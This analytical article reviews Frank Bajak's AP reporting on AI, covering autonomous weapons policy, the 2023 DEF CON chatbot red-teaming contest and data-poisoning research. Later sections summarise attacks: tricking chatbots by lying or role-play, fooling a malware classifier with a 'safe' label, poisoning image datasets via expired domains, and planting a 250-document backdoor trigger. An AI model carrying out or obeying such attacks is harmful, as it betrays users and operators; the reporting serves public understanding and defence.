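# Recurring themes in Frank Bajak's reporting on artificial intelligence

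## Frank Bajak's AI reporting and the people he quotes

Frank Bajak is an American journalist who worked for the Associated Press (AP) as technology editor, as a foreign correspondent in South America and later as a technology writer covering cybersecurity. Between January 2023 and May 2024 he wrote nine AP articles on artificial intelligence, most about its use by soldiers, spies and hackers. They are news stories and interviews, so readers have to infer his concerns from what he asserted, what he asked and whom he quoted.

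Bajak became AP's technology editor in 2000. He left that job to run the agency's Andean coverage from Bogotá, according to Talking Biz News' *AP names new technology editor* (2006). He still had the Andean post, by then in Lima, when Columbia University gave him a gold medal in the 2014 Maria Moors Cabot Prizes for reporting on Latin America and the Caribbean. The Associated Press reported in *Cabot Prize goes to 6 journalists for their work* that he spoke about data security at the ceremony. He said journalists who want people to trust them with delicate data "must know how to protect its integrity."

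AI was a secondary subject in his later reporting. One page of Fortune's index of his work lists fifteen AP stories from August 2023 to May 2024. Four are about AI, and most of the others are about hacking, especially the Russian and Chinese break-ins at Microsoft. The page for the preceding nine months is almost entirely about ransomware, data breaches and state hackers. The newest story in the index is from 23 May 2024, and by November 2025 Bajak was describing himself as formerly of the AP.

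### The articles

- January 2023: Bajak and Arhirova, *Drone advances in Ukraine could bring dawn of killer robots*, written with his AP colleague Hanna Arhirova, on how close the war had come to drones that pick their own targets.
- August 2023: a report, which Fortune republished, on a contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas to find flaws in eight AI models.
- November 2023: SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A* with Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.
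- November 2023: *Pentagon's AI Initiatives Accelerate Hard Decisions on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, on Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026.
- January 2024: *Small federal agency crafts standards for making AI safe, secure and trustworthy*, an interview with Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- February 2024: *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use...*, on state hackers' early experiments with large language models.
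- April 2024: *Competition to field military drone swarms could fuel global arms race*, on the United States and China.
- May 2024: SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A* with Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer.
- May 2024: *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, a long article that came with a shorter companion piece, *Takeaways*.

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Bajak usually calls these weapons "fully autonomous" and reserves "semi-autonomous" for drones such as the American Switchblade 600, where a person chooses the target on a live video feed and software completes the attack.

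Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Bajak contrasted them for general readers with conventional software, which follows step-by-step instructions written by programmers. He also uses the broader term "generative AI", which includes systems that make images and video.

Dual-use technology, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends, appears throughout these stories. A Ukrainian nonprofit converts cheap commercial drones into weapons. Security firms use machine learning to spot odd behaviour in a network, and intruders also use machine learning.

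### What a wire story can show about its author

Headlines are poor evidence of what Bajak thought important, because the newspapers, broadcasters and websites that receive a news agency's text often write their own headlines and may cut the copy. AP's headline for the Mulchandani interview was about the CIA technologist's "cautious embrace" of generative AI. Fortune ran the same interview as an ex-tech CEO explaining why AI is like "your 'crazy, drunk friend'". The long intelligence article went out under the headline *US Intelligence Agencies' Embrace of Generative AI Is at Once Wary and Urgent*, while Fortune led with the claim that the agencies had been three years ahead of ChatGPT.

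Facts and credits also vary from site to site. Fortune's copy of the DEF CON story lists about 2,200 competitors and Insurance Journal's lists 3,500, presumably because the two sites took different versions from the wire. The Atlantic Council credited the swarm article to the Washington Post, which had run AP's text, while the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, credited AP and Bajak. Quartz's index also credits a second AP technology writer, Michael Liedtke, on every Bajak story it lists, including the book reviews.

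AP also requires its staff to "refrain from declaring their views on contentious public issues", including on blogs, according to its news values, excerpted in *The AP guide on conflicts of interests and political activities* (2024). In May 2021 it dismissed Emily Wilder, a 22-year-old reporter little more than two weeks into the job, for breaking its social media rules (Fortune, 2021). So the lack of open opinion in Bajak's news stories doesn't show whether he had opinions. Evidence of them has to come from other sources, some of which deserve much more weight than others.

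Bajak's signed book reviews and personal posts are the best evidence of his own views, because a review is meant to give the writer's judgment and a personal post doesn't go through an editor. In March 2024, AP published his review of Byron Tau's *Means of Control*, a book about government purchases of personal data. Its opening paragraphs, in the Nashua Telegraph's *Book review* (2024), include the words "creepy" and "disturbing", which he would have had to attribute to someone else in a news story.

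Unattributed statements in a news article are in the reporter's own voice. A single one may be routine background or an editor's insertion, so repetition makes such a statement more telling. In the DEF CON article, Bajak wrote that security was "an afterthought" in the training of AI models, and further down he quoted a 2021 federal commission that had used the same word. He used it again in a question to Tabassi, according to the Associated Press' *Insider Q&A*. It also appears in the state hacker article, but that sentence begins with what critics contend, so it is hard to tell whose judgment the word expresses. Bajak may well have picked it up from the commission, but three uses in about six months suggest that he had adopted it.

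In a stronger case, a source had objected to Bajak's wording. In November 2023 Bajak asked Martell whether China was winning "the AI arms race". Martell called the metaphor "somewhat flawed" because AI is a set of technologies to judge case by case rather than a single weapon. Five months later Bajak wrote, without attribution, that the two countries "are engaged in an arms race for swarming drones". That claim is narrower than the one Martell rejected, so both men could be right, but Bajak kept the phrase after hearing the objection.

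Some of Bajak's sentences fall between asserting a claim and attributing it to a source, such as those that use "experts say." In the Replicator article, he writes that there is "little dispute" among scientists, industry experts and officials that the United States will soon have fully autonomous lethal weapons. He is asserting that a consensus exists, which is a weaker claim than saying the consensus is correct.

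His interview questions are weaker evidence of his own views. He told Martell that the consensus was that humans would end up in a supervisory role, able only to watch a weapon act by itself and abort if needed, and then asked, "Sound right?" He told Mulchandani that generative AI was about as sophisticated as an elementary school student. An interviewer may believe such a premise or may just want a reaction to it, and AP edited these interviews for length and clarity. The questions do show which subjects he thought an official should answer for.

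Bajak's choice of sources is even weaker evidence, because it depends on who will talk. The Ukrainian and Russian defence ministries did not answer AP's questions about autonomous weapons, China's foreign ministry did not respond to questions about swarms, and executives at Primer AI, which sells to intelligence agencies, declined interviews.

The endings of Bajak's articles are the weakest evidence of his own views. The Ukraine article ends with Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that the side whose drones are destroyed will have to surrender, and Putin clearly doesn't speak for Bajak. The swarm article ends with a joke about a soldier who turned out to own a virtual reality headset. Three other articles end with a speaker who sums up the unease in the story. In the Replicator and intelligence articles that speaker is a former official, and in the state hacker article it is Edward Amoroso,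 a New York University professor and former chief security officer of AT&T.

### Who speaks

The table counts the named people each article quotes or paraphrases, grouped by their role in the article. The counts for the swarm article are minimums because they come from a shortened text that PBS ran.

| Article | Officials and military | Former officials | Company people | Academics | Think tanks and analysts | Campaigners |
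|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DEF CON contest | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Martell interview | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replicator | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NIST interview | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State hackers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drone swarms | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Mulchandani interview | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intelligence agencies | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
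| Different people in all | 16 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Of the 49 people, 36 work or used to work for a government, or speak from experience in a company. These categories overlap. Christian Brose, for example, is counted under companies because he works for the arms maker Anduril, but he once ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The total also overstates how much Bajak relied on talking to officials, because about half of the sixteen officials, including Putin and the CIA director William Burns, seem to appear only through speeches, testimony or published remarks. The mix of sources also changes with the subject. The DEF CON article quotes no government officials, and its sources are mostly people who break AI systems or study how others do it.

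Bajak quotes five people besides Burns in more than one article. Martell ran machine learning at LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft before he joined the Pentagon. Mulchandani had been a Silicon Valley chief executive before the CIA made him its first chief technology officer in 2022. He had 25 years in the industry, according to the CIA (2023). Each of them probably appears repeatedly because Bajak used one conversation twice. For instance, both the interview and the Replicator article include Martell's comparison between weapons and the driver aids in his car.

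The other three are outsiders whom Bajak quoted again weeks or months later, which is better evidence of his preferences. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, wrote *Four Battlegrounds*, a book on AI and military power. He assesses programmes and rivals in the Replicator and swarm articles without taking much of a side. William Hartung, of the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, warns in the swarm article that American haste will make China move faster, and in the intelligence article that the military has a long record of "miracle weapons" that fell short. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran who co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, criticises AI companies in both the DEF CON and the state hacker articles. Bajak uses Hartung and McGraw to question what the officials and companies in the same story promise.

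Only one of the 49 people quoted is a campaigner. He is Toby Walsh, an Australian academic who campaigns against killer robots, and he is quoted once, in the Ukraine article. That article also describes activists collectively as resigned to restricting weapons they had hoped to ban, but it names no organisation, and no campaign organisation is quoted in any of the nine articles. The Quincy Institute comes closest because it argues for military restraint, but it is a think tank, and Hartung appears as a researcher.

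Bajak relied more on activists and outside researchers in his stories on spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone. Quartz's index includes one on journalists, lawyers and activists in Jordan hacked with the Pegasus program, "forensic probe finds", and another on an Egyptian opposition politician, "researchers find". The Jordan findings came from Access Now, a digital rights group, working with Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. An older headline in Fortune's index, on face scans for the US immigration agency ICE, begins "Activists Worry". So he was not generally reluctant to build a story on what such groups told him. The more likely explanation for the difference is that the spyware investigators had examined the phones and had evidence nobody else could supply. Opponents of autonomous weapons, by contrast, had arguments about machines that no country had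 yet been confirmed to have used to kill on their own, as Bajak and Arhirova wrote in January 2023. Most of what a reporter could learn about those machines came from the armies and companies developing them.

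## Responsibility for weapons that choose their own targets

Bajak's articles on Ukraine, Replicator and swarms all concern how much a person still decides after a weapon is launched. A person may choose each target or only supervise while the weapon chooses. A weapon can also be built so that nobody controls it after launch.

A person chooses each target for the Switchblade 600 and the similar Polish Warmate. These drones can hover over a target for minutes until there is a clean shot, according to Bajak and Arhirova.

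The crew of the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, supervises it while it operates. Bajak mentions the gun only in passing, but the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, explained how it works in a 2019 report on AI weapons. One radar searches for anything whose movement matches a library of known threats. When it finds a match, the gun fires 75 bullets a second, and another radar tracks the bullets so that the system can correct its aim.

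Bajak and Arhirova wrote that an "inconclusive" United Nations report suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had killed fighters in Libya in 2020 while in full-automatic mode. The manufacturer, STM, told AP that the report was speculative and that the drone cannot attack until an operator tells it to, which would put it in the same group as the Switchblade. The UN investigators were more guarded than AP's summary, writing that the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but not that one had definitely killed somebody in that mode.

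The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons slightly differently. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, counts a supervised weapon as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or a specific group that an operator has picked, such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as a specific group, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, even though a person had chosen the model.

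### How people end up supervising

Parts of the same argument recur across Bajak's articles, though no single article sets out all of it. Machines process information and react faster than people do, jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, and no one can hold back because their rivals will not. As a result, people end up supervising weapons that choose their own targets.

Bajak usually attributes the claim that such weapons are inevitable to someone else. In the Ukraine article, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital transformation minister, calls them "a logical and inevitable next step". In the swarm article, Chinese officials call AI weapons inevitable. The attribution is less clear in the Replicator article, which SecurityWeek ran. There, "experts say" that faster data processing and communication between machines "will inevitably relegate people to supervisory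 roles", but none of the experts he quotes makes that point. His next sentence begins "That's especially true if" and has no attribution, so he seems to have accepted what the experts told him.

The claim about speed is strongest for defence against missiles. People need about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, told the Center for Public Integrity that "there's no way a human can keep up". But a drone that can hover for minutes gives its operator time to decide. Fast recognition can also be wrong. The Center describes a test in Singapore in which a computer sorted 1.2 million images in 90 seconds and got 58 per cent right. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019. But in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published after the 2026 dispute between Anthropic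 and the Pentagon, a Ukrainian drone officer said that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes how Russia and Ukraine responded to jamming by developing drones that store the image of a target and keep following it after losing their signal. When that technology disappointed, both sides turned to fibre-optic drones, which a human pilot controls through a cable that jammers cannot affect, so jamming does not have to lead to autonomy. Most of the software in use takes over only after a person has picked the target. Jamming has therefore led both armies to automate navigation and the final approach much more than the choice of whom or what to attack.

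The evidence that rivals will not hold back is mostly what each side says about the other. Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel who co-founded a drone group, told Bajak and Arhirova that Russia would already have used autonomous killer drones if it had them. Adam Bartosiewicz, a vice president of the company that makes the Warmate, agreed that the Russians would have no scruples. Honchar also said that Ukraine's own commanders prohibited such weapons at the time, so a country fighting off an invasion was holding back. The two defence ministries did not answer when asked whether they would give up autonomous weapons if the other side did.

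The same pattern appears between the superpowers. Bajak reported that Washington says it must keep pace with Beijing, and Beijing says it must have the weapons because they are coming anyway. Each government's belief may make the other's true, and an arms control agreement would be an attempt to break that cycle.

A bigger problem with the conclusion is that the points about jamming and speed support weapons that nobody controls after launch, rather than supervised ones. An operator who has lost the link to a drone cannot abort its attack, and an operator who is much slower than the weapon will often abort too late. Rear Admiral David Hahn, who ran the US Office of Naval Research, made a related point to the Center for Public Integrity about his years with a submarine's reactor. His job was to supervise the machines and step in when necessary, but "many times you're not fast enough".

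### The responsible agent

In his interview, which SecurityWeek published, Craig Martell of the Pentagon responded to Bajak's premise about supervisory roles by talking about training with a technology until soldiers have "justified confidence" in it, without accepting or rejecting the premise. He gave a fuller answer in the Replicator article, saying that however autonomous the system, "there will always be a responsible agent" who understands its limits, has trained well with it, knows when it is fit to use and takes responsibility.

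Julie Adams, a robotics professor who has worked on swarm research with the US military, told Bajak for his swarm article about a 2023 exercise at Fort Moore, Georgia. One commander managed 45 drones for 2.5 hours after 20 minutes of training, an average of 3 minutes 20 seconds per drone.

The average is only a rough guide, because the commander may have given orders to whole groups at once or spent most of his time on a few drones in trouble. But he could not have studied 45 video feeds the way a Switchblade operator studies one. Twenty minutes is also not long to learn where a system fails, so Martell's condition of having trained well looks hard to meet, although Adams was impressed with the result. She described someone managing drones in an exercise, not approving strikes. If the drones had been armed and choosing their own targets, the commander would have been formally responsible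 for attacks he might have learned about only afterwards.

Martell's answer conflates accepting blame with deserving it. An army can require somebody by regulation to accept blame, but whether that person deserves it depends on what he or she knew and could control. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody might deserve blame for what a truly autonomous weapon does. He started from the premise that a just war requires somebody to bear responsibility for the deaths in it. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the risks and could not predict what the machine would choose. It would be unfair to blame the commander for choices that he neither made nor foresaw. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

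Marcus Schulzke replied in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already spread responsibility along a chain of command. Soldiers also make their own choices, yet their superiors answer for the orders, training and limits they gave them. Designers, officers and civilian leaders could each answer for their own part in what an autonomous weapon does. This view is close to Martell's but holds several agents responsible instead of one. It works well when a death can be traced to a bad decision, such as sending out an untested weapon, but less well when everyone was careful and the machine still killed the wrong people. Accidents with ordinary weapons can also happen even when everyone was careful, and few people conclude from them that the weapons are immoral.

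The strength of Sparrow's argument depends largely on how predictable the weapon is. Paul Selva, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, contrasted a machine that looks for a target "signature" written by programmers with one told to "go learn the signature" by itself. Sparrow's argument applies mainly to the machine that learns, because the makers of the programmed one know what it will look for.

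Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, trusted only wholly defensive weapons like the Phalanx to operate autonomously. He told Bajak he was less concerned about weapons making their own decisions than about systems that don't work as advertised or that kill civilians or friendly troops. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Finding who is responsible for a failure like that is a practical matter of establishing who tested the drone and who decided it was good enough.

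Jane Pinelis, who used to run AI assurance in Martell's office, told Bajak how hard it was to hire people who can test these systems. He then raised the possibility that the United States, under duress, might field weapons that had not fully passed their tests. She said the Pentagon was still assuming it had time to be rigorous, but that if it was "less than ready" when the moment came, "somebody is going to be forced to make a decision". That person would have to decide without the justified confidence in the weapon that Martell's responsible agent has.

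### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to pass a senior review, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

Bajak wrote in the Replicator article that it was unclear whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, "as required by a 2012 directive". The Department of Defense had replaced that directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in January 2023, ten months before his article, but the requirement still applied. Under both versions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Both exempt semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, such as the Phalanx.

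Neither version of the Defense Department's policy bans autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the policy. Both versions call instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining "appropriate".

Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change". That is mostly right, but a few of the edits bear on Bajak's argument:

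- Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft could not start picking new targets after losing its communications. The 2023 version has no such clause. However, a weapon with any autonomous mode now falls outside the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, so a drone that switched to choosing targets when jammed would normally need the senior review.
- The old exemption for supervised defence excluded selecting humans as targets. The new one covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, so the effect is much the same.
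- The 2012 waiver did not extend to the legal review. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of these weapons.

A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether a review was under way. At a briefing in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that repeated questions over several months also got no clear answer. The last clear answer dates from 2019, when a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or officials had waived it.

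### Cheap swarms

In the swarm article, Bajak wrote in his own voice that drone technology will be "far more difficult to contain than nuclear weapons". His reason is that software makes drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, possible. Software can be copied, while a nuclear bomb requires rare material that inspectors can look for. "Rogue nations and militants" could therefore acquire fleets of killer robots fairly cheaply. Analysts told him that China might offer the technology to America's enemies, thieves might steal it, or Russia, Israel, Iran or Turkey might share what they know.

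Autonomous weapons have already spread through sales. Israel sold the Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks radars by itself, to China and others. The necessary computers are also easy to get. Most developers in Ukraine run their models on the Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, according to Euromaidan Press. But good thermal cameras are expensive, and the software is only part of a working drone. Brian Streem, whose company makes drones for Ukraine that navigate by comparing terrain with stored images, called his neural network one piece alongside "35 other things that need to work well". Militants who stole the software would still have to solve those problems. Copying a working swarm is easier than inventing one, but Bajak's phrase "relatively easy and cheap" probably fits a handful of drones better than the thousands that American and Chinese planners have in mind.

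### The forecasts so far

Fedorov said in January 2023 that the potential for fully autonomous killer drones was great "in the next six months". The Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was using AI drones at scale by June 2025. It also relayed a report of Russian drones that fly in groups of two to six, choose targets themselves and can strike without an operator's approval. If the report is accurate, autonomous attacks had begun on a small scale nearly two years after Fedorov's six months ended. But more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts later told Euromaidan Press that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. One of them, Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the institute, said the automatic decision-making was "still missing".

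Wahid Nawabi, head of the Switchblade's maker AeroVironment, came closer on timing. In January 2023 he said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade pretty much existed and that the policy change to remove the human was about three years away. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego objected that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, a worry Shanahan shared. If an order to rewrite the policy counts as the change, Nawabi's forecast was off by about five months. But the directive already allowed autonomous weapons that passed the review, so a Switchblade without a human operator mainly needed approval under the existing policy.

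The Replicator programme missed its target. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months of August 2023 (Klare, 2023, *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*). Klare doubted that existing programmes could move so fast, and Bajak noted that many thought the timetable too ambitious. News reports in September 2025 put the number delivered in the hundreds, and the Pentagon handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

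The United States remained interested, though. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a year later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for drone operations. Specialists told Bajak in April 2024 that combat-ready swarms were about five years away, which would be around 2029.

### Other accounts of the same weapons

The Center for Public Integrity's report, written more than three years before Bajak's first weapons article, uses the same three premises but treats the outcome as undecided. Its main question is whether commanders will let robots decide to kill, especially when communications fail, and it includes Selva's call for a national debate. By November 2023, Bajak was reporting that there was little dispute that the United States would have such weapons, and he was asking who would answer for them and whether they would be ready.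 The Center also reported Work's argument, which Bajak's Ukraine and Replicator articles leave out, that AI would make weapons more discriminating and less likely to kill civilians. Readers need that argument to understand why some officials favour autonomy for reasons other than speed or fear of China.

Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, pressed the Pentagon harder than Bajak did. In March 2024 it and 13 other organisations sent the Pentagon a letter asking whether Replicator would involve autonomous lethal force. The Pentagon declined to reply, according to Public Citizen's *Deadly and Imminent*. The groups also rejected the kind of answer Martell had given, writing that autonomous weapons are unethical "no matter whether a human is 'ultimately' responsible", as quoted in Truthout's *New Report Warns Against Pentagon Project Potentially Developing “Killer Robots”*.

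Public Citizen concluded that "all signs point to" killer robots, but its evidence is weaker than that suggests. It relies heavily on the Pentagon's silence and on a contractor's remarks about violence that did not mention autonomy. The Switchblade 600, one of the weapons the Pentagon confirmed buying, needed a human to choose its targets when Bajak wrote about it. Bajak interpreted the Pentagon's vagueness more cautiously, suggesting with the analyst Paul Scharre that it might be keeping rivals guessing or might not have settled its plans. Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*.

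### The UN talks

Bajak and Arhirova wrote that nine years of UN talks in Geneva had made little headway and that the December 2022 session had ended with no new round scheduled. The talks did resume in March 2023. Later that year, governments told the expert group to draw up the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. In September 2025, forty-two states told the group in a joint statement that they wanted to start negotiating from its draft text, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

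Governments and NATO still describe the human role differently. The United States refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain to "meaningful human control", and NATO to "clear human responsibility", which is closest to Martell's answer. The UN expert group on these weapons works by consensus, so either the United States or Russia, which both opposed a ban in 2022, can block any text. The group's mandate called for it to report to a review conference in November 2026.

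## AI companies' security promises and the misuse of their models

Three things can go wrong with an AI model after its release. Attackers may trick it into breaking its rules or corrupt the data it learns from. People may use it to harm others while it works as designed, for instance to write scam emails. An agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, may do things its operator never authorised, with no attacker involved. Bajak wrote mainly about attacks in August 2023 and about harmful use in February 2024. He mentioned agents only briefly, at the end of the 2023 article.

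### The contest at DEF CON

Fortune ran Bajak's article on the last day of the contest. About 2,200 people had spent three days red-teaming eight large language models, attacking them or trying to make them misbehave. Bajak warned that the organisers would not publish the findings until about February 2024, and that fixing the flaws would take even longer and cost millions of dollars.

The flaws Bajak described all came from outside the contest. Tom Bonner of the security firm HiddenLayer had tricked a Google system into labeling malicious software harmless by adding a line that described it as safe. A team that included Carnegie Mellon researchers had automated attacks that made leading chatbots produce harmful content. Spammers had beaten Gmail's AI filter four times in late 2017 and early 2018. Bonner also thought companies were hiding serious attacks because no regulation stopped them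 from doing so.

Bajak contrasted these failures with the companies' promises. The companies called security and safety top priorities, and in July 2023 they had made voluntary commitments to the White House to submit their models to outside scrutiny. He then wrote that "there is worry the companies won't do enough", but didn't say who was worried. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, which supplied a model, conceded that understanding what models can do and how safe they are "is sort of an open area of scientific inquiry".

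The contest was an early test of that commitment, and the companies set limits on it. They took part only after the White House intervened, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, and the final report was unlikely to compare one firm's model with another's. Sven Cattell, founder of the AI Village, which hosted the contest, said the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". CyberScoop counted nine companies and Bajak eight models, probably because Microsoft took part but is not among the eight model builders listed in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

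On 3 April, *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) covered the results of the DEF CON red-teaming challenge, about two months after the date Bajak had given. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), describes more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. The tricks that worked best looked like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or claiming expertise. The organisers concluded that people who mean no harm can accidentally lead a model to tell them what they want to hear.

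They did not label the conversations by company, and some firms had supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with extra layers of protection. So the public could not use the results to check whether a particular company had kept its promises. Bajak doesn't seem to have returned to the subject, since neither Fortune's index nor Quartz's lists a story by him on the results.

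Other reporters paid more attention to the contestants, none of whom Bajak quotes. Shannon Bond's NPR report *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots*, published by Michigan Public, opens with a student who had never used AI before and got a chatbot to reveal a secret credit card number by lying about his name. Bond persuaded a chatbot to write about a "Great Depression of 1992", but could not get any to defame Taylor Swift. CyberScoop's Elias Groll met a man from Oklahoma who had asked about an early state politician and received a flattering text that left out the politician's part in passing racist laws.

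Bond and Groll showed more clearly than Bajak how a chatbot can mislead an ordinary person, which many of the challenges tested. Bajak covered corporate secrecy and weaknesses in training data, which nobody could have investigated in a 50-minute session at a laptop.

Groll also noticed that the judges could not always agree on what counted as a failure, a problem that Bajak missed. One contestant had led a model to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions. Some judges thought this was a judgement about the worth of people, and others thought it was about the value of a job. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, organisers of the 2024 contest tried to solve this by defining a flaw as a serious departure from the model's documentation, and contestants had to show statistically that it was likely to recur. CSET also found that "AI red-teaming"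 had come to mean testing a model by typing prompts. Security specialists traditionally use "red-teaming" to mean breaking into computer systems, which requires different skills.

### Whether security can be added later

Bajak probably took the word "afterthought" from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In 2021, the commission said that protecting AI systems had been an afterthought, with "rare exceptions". The commission's *Defending America in the AI Era* cites an estimate that less than 1 per cent of AI research money went to security, and a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to protect their systems.

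In 2023, Bajak himself used the word without qualification and applied it to the training of the new language models, most of which did not exist when the commission reported. He was more careful in 2024, adding "sometimes" in his question to Elham Tabassi of the standards agency NIST and "largely" in the sentence he attributed to unnamed critics.

Bajak's sources for this claim may all be right, but they are less independent of one another than they look. The commission, which issued its warning in 2021, took its survey from Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft and colleagues. Bajak also quotes Siva Kumar's 2023 book with Hyrum Anderson, which called the state of AI security "pitiable". An extract shows that the book in turn relies on the commission (Siva Kumar and Anderson, in *AI Security*). Andrew Moore, the former Google executive who told Bajak about attacks on the company's search software,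 had been a member of the commission.

Computer security veteran Gary McGraw mocked the idea of sprinkling "magic security dust" on finished systems or patching them "into submission". Tabassi largely agreed, telling Bajak that developers could not wait until people were using an AI system before trying to fix it. Her agency could do little to enforce that. It had just over a dozen people on the work and a deadline she had called "almost impossible". It would write standards but not decide which models had to undergo government tests.

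Cattell came to doubt the value of contests like the one he had helped to run. *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he called red-teaming "B.S." in the first *Hackers' Almanack*, which DEF CON published in February 2025. He reasoned that no small team can think of every way people will use a model. He also thought the public could not test a model properly while its intended behavior was so poorly documented.

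Cattell's remedy is close to the patching that McGraw ridiculed. He wanted companies and researchers to report and repair flaws together, as they do with ordinary software, so that any break would be "expensive and short lived" (Axios, *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says*). The Carnegie Mellon team had suggested that the nature of these models may make attacks inevitable. If so, careful design will reduce the number of flaws, but companies will still have to repair models after release, and Cattell's approach is the more practical of the two.

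### The $60 poisoning claim

Data poisoning means corrupting part of a model's training data so that the model later behaves wrongly. Bajak wrote that "corrupting just 0.01% of a model was enough to spoil it" and could cost as little as $60. He was describing *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), in which the 0.01 per cent is a share of the training data, not of a model. The researchers did not tamper directly with the model, which is the set of numbers a computer learns from that data.

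The researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two public collections of captioned images for $60. Bajak called these collections "two models". In the smaller one, LAION-400M, that share is about 40,000 pictures. The publishers of such collections distribute lists of web addresses instead of the pictures themselves, so when a website's registration lapses, whoever buys the name can decide what later downloaders receive from it.

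The researchers bought such sites, returned an error message to every request for a picture, and counted the downloads they could have poisoned, more than 800 in six months. Bajak also wrote, incorrectly, that they "posted bad data on them". The researchers looked for signs that anybody had actually carried out the attack and found none.

The researchers measured the effect on a model separately, using a private copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection, an image recognition model misidentified a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. Bajak overstated the damage, because the attack was meant to cause errors on particular pictures rather than ruin the model. He also overstated the amount of bad data needed by a factor of 40.

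The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage of a language model's training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

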